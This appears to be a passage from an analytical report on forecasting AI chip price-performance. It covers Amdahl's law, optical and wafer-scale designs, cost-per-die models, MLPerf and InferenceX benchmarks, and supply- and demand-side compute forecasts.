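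However, LENS requires measurements taken on the physical chip. These apply only to that chip, and Park and colleagues leave open whether they can be scaled to another. LENS also does not account for queues. It can help a forecaster establish the performance of an existing TPU but not predict that of the next one.

The tests also give a reason to distrust estimates based on specifications alone. On a GPU, larger batches raise throughput until the chip is saturated. On the TPU v6e, a 7-billion-parameter model reached its highest throughput at a batch size of 16 for news articles and research papers, but at 8 for chats and stories. This happened because the compiler had produced faster programs for some sizes than for others, which no one could have predicted from a specification sheet.

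### Amdahl's law

The designer of an unbuilt chip usually has an estimate of how fast its main circuit will be. Amdahl's law converts this into a limit on the speed of a whole program. If the chip speeds up a share *f* of the original running time by a factor *P*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *P*).

As *P* grows, the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − *f*). If matrix multiplication takes 77% of processing time, speeding up only that step gives an overall speedup of at most 1 / 0.23, or about 4.3.

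| Matrix multiplication's share of time | Speedup if it is 10 times faster | Speedup if it is free |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 73% | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 77% | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The shares of 65% for generating tokens and 73% for reading prompts come from Zhang and colleagues' example of a 32-billion-parameter model on A100s.

Running operations at the same time, as a TPU does, doesn't raise the limit. In the 77% case, the other operations still take 23% of the original time, although matrix multiplication now has to be only 3.3 times faster to finish in that time. To get more than a 4.3-fold speedup, the designer has to speed up the other operations too.

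Even the 4.3 figure assumes that the chip also fetches numbers from memory instantly. A chip with the same memory as before would hardly speed up token generation for a single user.

### Optical and analog chips

Analog chips represent numbers as physical quantities, such as voltages or the brightness of light. A lens, for instance, performs a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, as light passes through it. The calculation itself takes almost no time. But the data starts and ends in digital memory, so the system has to convert it to analog form and back.

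Meech, Tsoutsouras and Stanley-Marbell (2023), in *The Data Conversion Bottleneck in Analog Computing Accelerators*, used Amdahl's law to calculate how much programs could be sped up by an optical chip that does Fourier transforms and convolutions, the sliding weighted sums common in image processing. They ran 27 programs on an ordinary processor and measured how much time these two operations took. They then assumed that an ideal optical chip would do both instantly, and that moving and converting data would take no time.

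| Program | Share of time sped up | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution alone | 99.4% | 159 |
| Fourier transform alone | 97.8% | 45 |
| Running an image-recognition network | 63% | 2.7 |
| Running a speech-recognition model | 35% | 1.5 |
| Training an image-recognition network | 11% | 1.1 |

The median speedup over all 27 programs was 1.94. The mean was 9.39, but it falls to 1.95 without the two programs that only perform convolutions or Fourier transforms. The researchers' prototype, built from a laser, a light modulator and a camera, did much worse than the ideal. It took 5.2 seconds to perform a Fourier transform, spending over 99% of that time moving data, while software took 0.22 seconds. Faster parts would help, since the prototype's data links were designed for ordinary displays.

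These results don't apply directly to language models because most of the 27 programs simulate optical experiments. Language models spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which Meech and colleagues consider a more promising use of optics.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, estimated the energy that an optical chip would need for that. To multiply an *n* × *d* table by a *d* × *k* table, it uses

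energy = (*nd* + *dk*) × loading cost + *nk* × reading cost + *ndk* × cost of one optical multiplication.

Doubling all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication requires eight times as many multiplications, but only four times as many numbers to load and read. Loading and reading usually use most of the energy, so an optical chip's advantage over digital chips grows with the size of the model. The light needed per multiplication also falls as the model gets wider.

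| Projected energy advantage over an A100 | Size of model | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 times | 530 billion parameters | Components as efficient as existing ones, working together at high speed and large scale |
| About 8,500 times | 4 quadrillion parameters | The same, with a model about 7,500 times larger |
| Over 100,000 times | 4 quadrillion parameters | Also 4-bit numbers, memory access at a fifth of the energy, and converters twice as efficient |

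Anderson and colleagues ran samples of a small model's multiplications on a real optical device and showed that the model could tolerate the device's errors. Their energy figures are calculated for a device that does 10 million multiplications at a time, 10 billion times a second, whereas existing prototypes are much slower or much smaller. The calculations also assume that parameters stay in place once loaded. If each device held one parameter for each multiplication it does at a time, keeping 530 billion parameters in place would take 53,000 devices, and the energy estimate doesn't include the cost of buying them.

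Energy savings also have a limited effect on price-performance. If energy accounts for 9% of the cost, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, free energy would increase computation per dollar by only 10%, plus any gain from savings on cooling and power supply.

The A100 dates from 2020, and Anderson and colleagues expect the energy efficiency of digital chips to improve tenfold every seven years. At that rate, digital chips would improve about 27-fold if the optical chip takes ten years to develop. Its 140-fold advantage would then shrink to about fivefold, unless its own electronics also improve.

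The claim of over 100,000 times also depends on much better converters. Meech and colleagues calculated that the converters would have to use 1/32 of the energy per bit of the two that Anderson and colleagues started from. Meech and colleagues compared this target with 647 published designs for analog-to-digital converters and found it more than ten times better than the best available trade-off between speed and power. They also noted that digital chips can benefit from 4-bit numbers more easily than analog chips can.

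Patel and Singh (2026) say in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that optical computing is not yet ready for production use with the largest models. Other analog chips are on the market, and Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) list five analog products among more than 100 accelerators in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*. But they compare announced peak speed and power, so their survey can't show how these chips perform on real work.

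### A thousandfold gain on paper

Silverbrook (2025), in *ZettaLith*, claims a similarly large gain for a digital design. ZettaLith would join 172 stacks of logic chips and 172 memory stacks on a single silicon wafer. It could only run language models in 4-bit arithmetic, not train them. Silverbrook projects 1,047 times the throughput of a leading GPU rack of 2025 and 2,325 times the throughput per dollar.

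Silverbrook, who has applied for 38 patents on parts of the system, says that he has neither simulated nor built it and that the projections are near the upper limit. He started with a target of 1,000 times and adjusted the design until the calculations reached it. He divided the gain in throughput among seven improvements, each worth a factor of between 1.9 and 3.9, and adjusted these factors so that their product matched the total. Because the factors are multiplied together, the total is very sensitive to shortfalls in them. If each fell short by 20%, the total would drop from 1,047 to about 220, and if each fell short by a third, to about 60.

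The 1,047 figure also compares peak arithmetic rates, which are a poor guide to how fast the system would generate tokens. The comparison rack's implied throughput matches that of 72 GB200s, whose combined memory bandwidth is 576 TB/s. If each of ZettaLith's memory stacks supplied 2 TB/s, the total would be 344 TB/s. To keep its arithmetic units busy on any model whose parameters are read from those stacks, ZettaLith would have to process about 550,000 tokens at a time, compared with about 300 for a GB200 using 4-bit numbers. Reading long prompts for many users might supply that many tokens, but generating replies would require half a million simultaneous conversations. With only a few users, ZettaLith could be slower than the GPU rack.

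### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Groq and Cerebras avoid the memory bottleneck by storing parameters on the chip itself, in a fast type of memory called SRAM. SRAM takes up much more space per bit than the memory beside a GPU, so each chip holds little. Patel and Singh give these figures:

| | H100 | Groq LPU | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory for parameters | 80 GB beside the chip | 0.23 GB on the chip | 44 GB on the chip |
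| Bandwidth of that memory | 3.35 TB/s | 80 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Published peak at 16 bits (teraFLOP/s) | about 990, dense | 188 | 125,000, sparse |

Serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 Groq chips. Their combined 8-bit throughput equals that of about 218 H100s, although two H100s have enough memory for the same model. A comparison by FLOP/s therefore makes Groq's system look very wasteful, but the system gives each user about 300 tokens per second, roughly ten times as many as an H100, according to Patel and Singh.

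The roofline doesn't work well for these chips either. The usual formula divides the bytes read by the bandwidth of external memory, which the Groq chip doesn't use. On-chip bandwidth can replace it, but the result depends on how the chips share the work. At 8 bits, the model takes up 70 GB. If all 576 chips read their parts at once, they would finish in 1.5 microseconds. If they worked one after another, each on its own layers, reading would take 0.9 ms. At 300 tokens per second, each token actually takes 3.3 ms, so communication between chips and other delays probably account for much of that time.

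Cerebras makes its WSE-3 chip from a whole wafer and publishes the chip's peak throughput only with sparsity. Total Processing Performance counts dense arithmetic, so the published figure isn't enough to calculate it. The WSE-3 is equivalent to about 63 H100s if sparsity doubles the figure, as it does for NVIDIA's chips, but only about 13 if sparsity multiplies it by ten. The chip's 44 GB can hold about 22 billion 16-bit parameters. A larger model needs several wafers or external memory, so the speed of those connections matters again.

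Chip counts are just as misleading. SambaNova's SN40L combines on-chip memory with two slower kinds, and reportedly serves a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 chips, compared with 576 for Groq. To compare such systems by cost, a forecaster needs the price of the whole system and the number of tokens it produces at a stated speed per user. Some buyers will pay a lot for speed, as OpenAI did in January 2026 when it signed a contract worth over $10 billion with Cerebras, partly to get faster responses.

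### What an unbuilt chip would cost

A chip that nobody has made has no price, so an analyst has to add up the cost of its parts:

production cost = (silicon + memory + packaging and testing) / share of finished packages that work,

full cost per chip = production cost + design cost / number of chips sold.

Manufacturers make chips on round silicon wafers, usually 300 mm across, and cut each wafer into rectangular dies. For a die with an area of *A* square millimetres,

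dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² / *A* − π × 300 / √(2*A*).

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. Some of the others will have defects. If defects occur at random, with an average of *D* per unit of area, the share of dies without any, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*).

The H100's die measures 814 mm², so a wafer holds about 63. If we assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a wafer price of $16,000, about 28 of those dies (44%) have no defects, and each good die costs about $570. A die half the size would cost about $170, because more fit on a wafer and a larger share of them work. Two small dies would therefore cost 40% less than one large one, although joining them makes the packaging more expensive.

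Actual yields are usually higher than this formula suggests, because designers include spare circuits and can still sell a chip with a few faulty ones. Cerebras could not make its chip without this tolerance for faults, because at the same defect density each of its wafers would have about 46 defects, and the formula would give a yield of practically zero.

The die is often one of the cheaper parts. If the chip has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes, packaging and testing cost $1,000, and 95% of finished packages work, then a $570 die gives a production cost of ($570 + $2,880 + $1,000) / 0.95, or about $4,700. Doubling the defect density would raise this cost by 16%, while doubling the price of memory would raise it by 65%.

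Design cost can matter more than either. The table assumes that designing the chip costs $500 million.

| Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Full cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $54,700 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $9,700 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $5,200 |

An estimate for a new company's chip depends heavily on how many the company will sell, which is hard to know before anyone has tested the chip.

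The analyst also has to add the seller's margin to the production cost before comparing it with a GPU's price. At a gross margin of 75%, the chip in this example would sell for about $18,700, four times its production cost. Silverbrook's two ratios imply that a ZettaLith rack would cost 45% as much as the GPU rack, but he leaves the cost model to a supplement, so it is hard to tell whether the projected advantage allows for such a margin.

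### Models based on physical limits

Forecasts for the 2030s concern chips that nobody has even designed. In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated how fast GPUs could become before transistors, the switches that make up a chip's circuits, get too small to shrink further. Their model works as follows:

1. Fit the 32-bit throughput of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to two features, transistor size and number of cores.
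2. Extend the past trends in both features.
3. Stop the shrinking at a randomly chosen limit, usually between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower figure is roughly the size of a silicon atom.
4. Let the number of cores keep growing until each core has as few transistors as it can work with. The lowest number in the data was 600,000, or 2.4 million among GPUs used for machine learning.
5. Repeat the calculation 1,000 times with different limits.

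The median projected date is 2030 for transistors to stop shrinking and 2033 for core counts to stop growing. Throughput is projected to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu convert this into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. They seem to have mistakenly left out the step of dividing by the chip's price, because a chip running at 10^14 FLOP/s does only about 10^22 FLOP in three years. For a $10,000 chip, the range would be 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar.

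The predicted plateau begins in 2027 at the earliest, so it is too early to test the model. But the model's measure of throughput has become less relevant to AI because it excludes tensor cores. The H100's 32-bit throughput without tensor cores is 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, just below the predicted range, while its dense 16-bit throughput with them is about 15 times higher. AI chips can therefore pass 10^15 FLOP/s, as the B200 has, without contradicting the forecast.

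The B200 also shows that chips can improve without transistors getting much smaller. NVIDIA makes it by joining two large dies, using a variant of the H100's manufacturing process. If each die is about as big as the H100's, throughput per unit of silicon rose by only about 14%. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected larger chips to raise performance but not necessarily price-performance. By Epoch AI's prices, the GB200 offers 76% more performance per dollar than the H100, because price rose much less than area.

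Experts disagree about how close the limit is. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that shrinking would level off around 2028. Veedrac's *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) argues that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending partly on whether manufacturers can stack circuits in layers. The model leaves out such stacking.

Costs may stop falling before transistors stop shrinking. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the density of the most advanced chips is still growing exponentially, but density at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago. GPU price-performance has kept improving since then through tensor cores, shorter number formats and other design changes. If transistors stopped shrinking, price-performance would therefore keep improving for a while, but the gains would depend even more on such changes.

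## Benchmarks of complete systems

A benchmark of a complete system runs a whole model on the hardware a buyer would use, from one server to a cluster of thousands of chips, and measures how much work the system does. The result reflects the effects of the network, the software and how the operator batches requests. If the test runs long enough, it also reflects the effects of failures.

These factors can outweigh the specifications. NVIDIA sells its GB200 and GB300 chips in racks of 72 linked GPUs, called NVL72. On paper, a GB300 offers at most 1.5 times the throughput of a GB200 for 1.2 times the cost, or 1.25 times as much per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports a measured gain of up to 2.31 times on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A more efficient way of dividing the model among the GPUs fits in the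 GB300's larger memory but not in the GB200's.

Memory also limits how many conversations a server can keep ready. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed the work of coding agents on eight-GPU servers. The B300 server held about 43 million tokens of past conversation in GPU memory, which supplied 91% of what the server needed while running 384 sessions. The B200 server held 22 million tokens, which supplied only 73% of what it needed with about half as many sessions. It had to fetch the rest from slower memory or recompute it.

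Software can affect throughput even when the hardware stays the same. In another test on GB200s, one way of dividing requests among the GPUs gave 40% less throughput than another, because it often sent later requests in a conversation to a GPU that had no record of the earlier ones.

### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a set of tests published by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality. Chip makers and cloud companies run the tests themselves and submit the results. In the Closed division, they must all train the same reference model, which makes the results easier to compare.

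One test in the November 2026 round, version 6.1, used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* lists most of the times below (Ironwood is Google's name for the TPUv7). CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's GPUs, reports the time for 256 Rubins, NVIDIA's successor to Blackwell.

| Chips | Minutes to target | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 256 GB300 | 31.96 | 136 |
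| 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 137 |
| 10,240 GB300 | 1.38 | 236 |
| 256 Rubin | 17.65 | 75 |
| 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | 71 |
| 2,048 Ironwood | 5.03 | 172 |
| 4,096 Ironwood | 2.62 | 179 |
| 8,192 Ironwood | 1.70 | 232 |

Using ten times as many GB300s made training only 5.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 58%. Google advertises 96% efficiency for Ironwood up to 4,096 chips, but at 8,192 it drops to 74%. Splitting a fixed job among more chips gives each chip less work between data exchanges. Larger clusters also tend to process more data per step and may need more data in total to reach the target. A frontier training run gives each chip far more work, so these losses do not predict its utilisation.

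The test is too short to show the effect of failures. If a cluster of 10,240 GPUs had a failure every five hours, the chance of one during a 1.38-minute test would be about 0.5%. A hundred-day run would have about 480 failures.

MLPerf doesn't report costs, but an analyst can add them. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that owning and running each GPU costs $1.84 an hour for a GB200, $2.36 for a GB300 and $3.57 for a Rubin. At those rates, the test costs $323 on 1,024 GB300s and $252 on 1,024 Rubins. Rubin is 1.94 times as fast as the GB300 but gives only 1.28 times as much training per dollar. Ironwood needs more chip-hours than either, but the run on 2,048 chips costs $208 at the earlier estimate of $1.21 an hour for a customer who buys TPUs.

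CoreWeave itself compared its Rubins with an equal number of the older GB200s. The Rubins trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 1.9 times as fast. A Rubin costs 1.94 times as much per hour, so training per dollar improves by about 40% for the large model and not at all for the small one.

All MLPerf submitters have a commercial interest in the results, and they choose which tests to enter and at what size. NVIDIA came first in every test but was also the only company to enter them all, as Koparkar (2026) notes for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*. AMD's largest system had 128 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. MLCommons publishes the times but did not verify CoreWeave's claim of a 2.7-fold speedup.

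### Utilisation in training

A training time shows which system is faster, but the formula for training compute requires utilisation, which developers of the largest models seldom publish. The table combines the figures given earlier for Llama 3.1 and Beam with a GPT-3 benchmark from SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025). The last column is utilisation multiplied by dense peak throughput.

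| Run | Chip and format | Utilisation | Useful teraFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100, 16-bit | 38–43% | 375–425 |
| GPT-3 benchmark, January 2024 | H100, 16-bit | 34% | 340 |
| GPT-3 benchmark, December 2024 | H100, 16-bit | 54% | 530 |
| GPT-3 benchmark, January 2024 | H100, 8-bit | 29.5% | 580 |
| GPT-3 benchmark, December 2024 | H100, 8-bit | 39.5% | 780 |
| Beam, steady state | B300, 16-bit | 21% | 470 |
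| Beam, including restarts | B300, 16-bit | 18% | 405 |

In the 16-bit benchmark, better software raised throughput on the same chips by more than half in under a year. Training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens would have taken about 260,000 H100-hours at the start of 2024 and 164,000 at the end of the year.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic lowers utilisation but raises throughput. In December 2024, the 8-bit version used only 39.5% of its peak, but its peak is twice the 16-bit peak, so it did 46% more useful arithmetic than the 16-bit version. A forecaster who applied the 16-bit utilisation of 54% to the 8-bit peak would overestimate throughput by 37%.

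New hardware can start well below these levels. SemiAnalysis calculated that a GB200 had to be 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to justify its higher cost. In August 2025 the firm found that nobody was yet using GB200 racks for the largest training runs, because the racks were unreliable and their software was immature. Buyers had been spending heavily on the racks since late 2024, so for several months the average dollar bought more peak FLOP/s but no more capacity for the largest runs.

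### From hourly cost to cost per token

For inference, benchmarks usually express price-performance as the cost of a million tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600).

A GPU that costs $2.36 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.66.

The result depends heavily on how fast each user receives tokens. The next table extends the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model on a B200, rented at $8.50 an hour, with 1,000 tokens of conversation per user. Each step takes 2.6 ms to read the parameters, regardless of the number of users, plus 0.053 ms per user for attention.

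| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 377 | 377 | $6.26 |
| 16 | 290 | 4,600 | $0.51 |
| 64 | 167 | 10,700 | $0.22 |
| 250 | 63 | 15,700 | $0.15 |

The cost on the same chip varies by a factor of more than 40 depending on the speed per user, which the industry calls interactivity. A useful benchmark therefore compares systems at the same interactivity or plots the whole curve of cost against interactivity.

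The cost per token also depends on which tokens the benchmark counts. In a common test with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, counting both makes the cost per token look one-ninth as high as counting output alone.

### InferenceX and Artificial Analysis

SemiAnalysis runs the InferenceX benchmark, which it launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. Chen, Patel and Nishball argued in *InferenceMAX™* (2025) that hardware improves yearly while software improves daily, so a benchmark published once soon goes out of date. InferenceMAX therefore ran every night, as Tom's Hardware reported. By August 2026 the project used more than 1,000 chips of about nine types. It measures throughput at a range of speeds per user, then uses SemiAnalysis' cost estimates to calculate dollars per million tokens.

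The original tests used requests of fixed length. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays 393 recorded sessions of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so the result depends on how well the system stores and retrieves earlier text. Fixed-length tests mostly exclude this reuse, so they measure the chip and its kernels more directly.

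SemiAnalysis publishes its code, logs and results, so others can check the throughputs, though not the cost estimates. Engineers from NVIDIA and AMD help tune the software for the benchmark, so a chip's score partly reflects how much effort its maker has put into tuning. Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X performed well on some models with AMD's own serving software but much worse with the open-source software most customers prefer.

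Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses rental prices instead. In one test, it divides the rent by the throughput a system can sustain while each query receives 30 tokens a second. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* says the results represent what customers experience, not the hardware's maximum performance.

Its newer test, AgentPerf, measures how many coding agents a system can run at once without falling below a set speed. It replays recorded sessions, with requests averaging about 27,000 tokens, and simulates the pauses while an agent uses other software. The company keeps the test sessions private so that chip makers can't optimise for them. The main result is agents per megawatt, since many operators are short of electricity. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200, but NVIDIA chose which model and speed target to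 highlight.

### Vera Rubin against GB200

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack shows how much a comparison depends on its conditions. In July 2026, CoreWeave published results from an engineering sample running DeepSeek R1 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified these results, but they compared them with their own InferenceX results for Blackwell and included costs in the comparison.

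The detailed comparison in their article doesn't support its opening claim that Rubin has five times the performance per dollar of "GB200 NVL72 today". Against a GB200 with July 2026 software, Rubin's advantage was 1.5 to 3 times. It reached five times only against a GB200 with 2025 software, or against a GB300 at 300 tokens a second per user, a speed the GB300 could barely manage and the GB200 could not reach.

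| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's advantage per dollar over GB200, July 2026 software | Over GB200, 2025 software | Implied gain in GB200's own performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speeds, up to about 100 | about 1.5 times | just over 2 times | about 1.4 times |
| 150 | between 1.5 and 3 times | nearly 8 times | 2.7 to 5.3 times |
| 200 | 3 times | 5 times | about 1.7 times |
| 250 | 3 times | – | – |
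| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | – | – |

High speeds are expensive even on Rubin. Raising the speed from 300 to 350 tokens a second per user cut its output per megawatt from 96,446 to 70,703 tokens a second, so each token cost 36% more. At the higher speed, a million output tokens cost $4.18.

NVIDIA has announced a tenfold cut in the cost per token for Rubin. The CoreWeave results include a tenfold gain in output per megawatt, measured at 150 tokens a second against GB200 running 2025 software. Rubin costs more per megawatt to own, so the gain per dollar on the same workload and baseline is about eightfold. If GB200 runs software from July 2026 instead, the gain per dollar is at most threefold.

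Another tenfold figure comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons inference test. NVIDIA claims that Rubin delivers more than ten times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, at the same response speed. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* notes that this result was preliminary and awaited confirmation by MLCommons. If it holds, the gain per dollar would be about ninefold, based on the ratio of power to cost in Ibarra and colleagues' comparison. That is plausible because a model this large benefits more from Rubin's extra memory bandwidth than DeepSeek R1 does. But it would apply to one workload at one speed, and Rubin's gain per dollar in training is closer to 1.3 times.

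### How software changes a chip's score

The last column of the Rubin table is the ratio between the two comparisons. Rubin's performance is the same in both, so the difference must come from the GB200. The GB200's performance per dollar at 150 tokens a second rose at least 2.7-fold in about a year, mainly through software. That may be as much as buyers would gain by replacing the GB200 with Rubin.

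Other evidence suggests that such gains are common. DataCentreNews UK reported that NVIDIA claimed four months of software work had made the GB200 up to five times as fast when users need quick replies. In MLPerf Training v6.1, software raised throughput on unchanged hardware by about 20% for AMD and by 20–85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model. Rankings can also change within days. Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar in one comparison until 21 August 2026, when an update to the open-source software vLLM put the B200 ahead.

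The estimated rate of progress therefore depends on the date of measurement. If GB200 and Rubin are two years apart, an eightfold gain means growth of 183% a year, a threefold gain means 73%, and a 1.5-fold gain means 22%.

A company choosing hardware today should compare both chips with today's software. That comparison understates the long-run gain between generations, because the older chip's software has had more time to improve. Comparing each chip soon after its launch seems fairer for a forecast, though it probably overstates the gain from Blackwell to Rubin. Engineers had to rewrite their kernels for Blackwell, while Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels from the start, so Rubin's early software is more mature than GB200's was. Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman, the generation after Rubin, to need new kernels again. Its first benchmarks may therefore make it look worse than it will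 after a year.

If a price-performance trend already includes software gains such as faster kernels, adding a separate allowance for rising utilisation would count those gains twice.

### Why the TPU v6e can be cheap to make and expensive per token

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100. In a test by Artificial Analysis, however, the H100 was the cheaper of the two. Aigazine reports that with Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens a second, a million input and output tokens cost $1.06 on the H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on the TPU v6e.

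The two comparisons differ by a factor of about 28. Suppose, for illustration, that both chips rent for $2.50 an hour. The H100 must then produce about 655 tokens a second and the v6e about 135. The gap has two parts:

1. Epoch AI uses what Google pays for a v6e, which is 6.3 times less than the price of an H100. At equal rents, the customer gets none of that advantage.
2. The v6e has 93% of the H100's peak performance but delivers only 21% of its tokens, a further factor of 4.5.

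Memory probably explains much of the second part. A v6e has 32 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB. The 16-bit parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, which would leave 116 GB for users' conversations on eight v6es and 500 GB on eight H100s. The H100s can therefore serve far larger batches, and each also reads its memory about twice as fast.

A small test by Trelis, in *TPU vs GPU*, supports the same conclusion. Running a 27-billion-parameter model, eight v6e chips generated tokens for each request only slightly faster than a single H200.

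The choice of model can also put TPUs at a disadvantage. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* explains that recent TPUs multiply matrices in blocks of 256 by 256. The open model gpt-oss-120B uses attention heads 64 numbers wide, so the chip fills most of each block with zeros. Google has an interest in blaming the model, but a customer who runs it on TPUs will still get the lower throughput. Developers who design their own models, as Google does, can avoid the problem.

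So both rankings can be right. Epoch AI's figure is useful for estimating how much peak compute Google gets for its money, and the Artificial Analysis result for estimating what an outside customer paid to run one model. Neither applies to all TPUs. In an InferenceX test at 100 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis put the cost of a million tokens at $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. That test used a newer TPU with more memory, and counted the cost of ownership instead of rent.

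### The Inference Performance Index

Benchmarks cover only some chips and models, so they can't directly show how much inference capacity the world has. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November. The index is an estimate of that capacity calculated from specifications, not a measurement.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on iXBT, describes an index that estimates how many agent requests a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The estimate depends on compute, memory capacity and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for low-precision number formats. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, although its peak 8-bit throughput is only about 2.3 times as high.

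Li applies the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to get the growth figures given earlier, 4.6-fold for agent capacity and 2.6-fold for peak 8-bit compute. Both figures compare all chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. The 90% interval for agent capacity is 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the peak compute and about 73% of the agent capacity.

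The index doesn't account for software quality or the details of particular models. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would stay the same. If only Blackwell chips did, growth would drop from 4.6-fold to somewhere above 2.9-fold, depending on how many Blackwell chips were already in use in mid-2025.

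Speed requirements can widen the gap between chips further than the index suggests. In AgentPerf, the GB300's advantage over the H200 is up to 20-fold per megawatt, and it is larger per chip because a GB300 uses more power. The ratio may be so large because the H200 can run very few agents at the required speed, as with the GB300 in the comparison with Rubin at 300 tokens a second.

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. The next generation also brings a smaller gain on the index, with Rubin scoring 2.2 times as high as the GB300. Rubin costs about 1.5 times as much per hour to own, which reduces the gain in agent capacity per dollar to about 1.5 times.

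## Compute forecasts and how their hardware assumptions have fared

Forecasters project training compute in two main ways. One is to estimate how much money a developer will spend and convert it into computation using a price-performance figure. The other is to estimate how many chips factories will produce and how many of them the developer will get. Ajeya Cotra used the first method in her 2020 report on AI timelines, and Romeo Dean used the second in his April 2025 supplement to *AI 2027*. Both forecasts are now old enough to compare with later data.

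### Starting from spending or from production

The spending, or demand-side, method uses the formula

training compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar.

FLOP per dollar is the total computation a chip delivers for each dollar spent on it. It equals price-performance (peak FLOP/s per dollar), times utilisation, times the number of seconds over which the owner spreads the chip's cost. An H100 that costs $50,000 installed, runs at 40% utilisation and has its cost spread over four years delivers about 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

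The production, or supply-side, formula has no dollars in it:

training compute = chip area × FLOP/s per unit of area × developer's share × share of its chips used for the run × utilisation × seconds of training.

Chip area means the combined silicon area of all the AI chips in the world. The forecaster uses price-performance only afterwards, if they want to know what the developer will have to pay.

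Both methods describe the same chips, so for the market as a whole their growth rates have to agree:

growth in spending × growth in FLOP/s per dollar = growth in chip area × growth in FLOP/s per unit of area.

Dean expected the chip area produced annually to grow 1.65-fold a year and throughput per unit of area to grow 1.35-fold, so the total throughput of each year's chips would grow 2.23-fold. If price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year, spending has to grow about 1.6-fold. His figures for worldwide spending on AI data centres nearly match this, rising from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, or 1.55-fold a year. A forecaster who assumed that spending would double every year, with the same growth in price-performance, would be predicting 2.8-fold growth in throughput and would need to explain where the extra chips would come from.

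The main weakness of the demand-side method is that it treats price-performance as a property of the technology. When many buyers want the same chips, sellers raise prices, as happened with chip rents in 2026, and a larger budget then buys less computation than the formula predicts.

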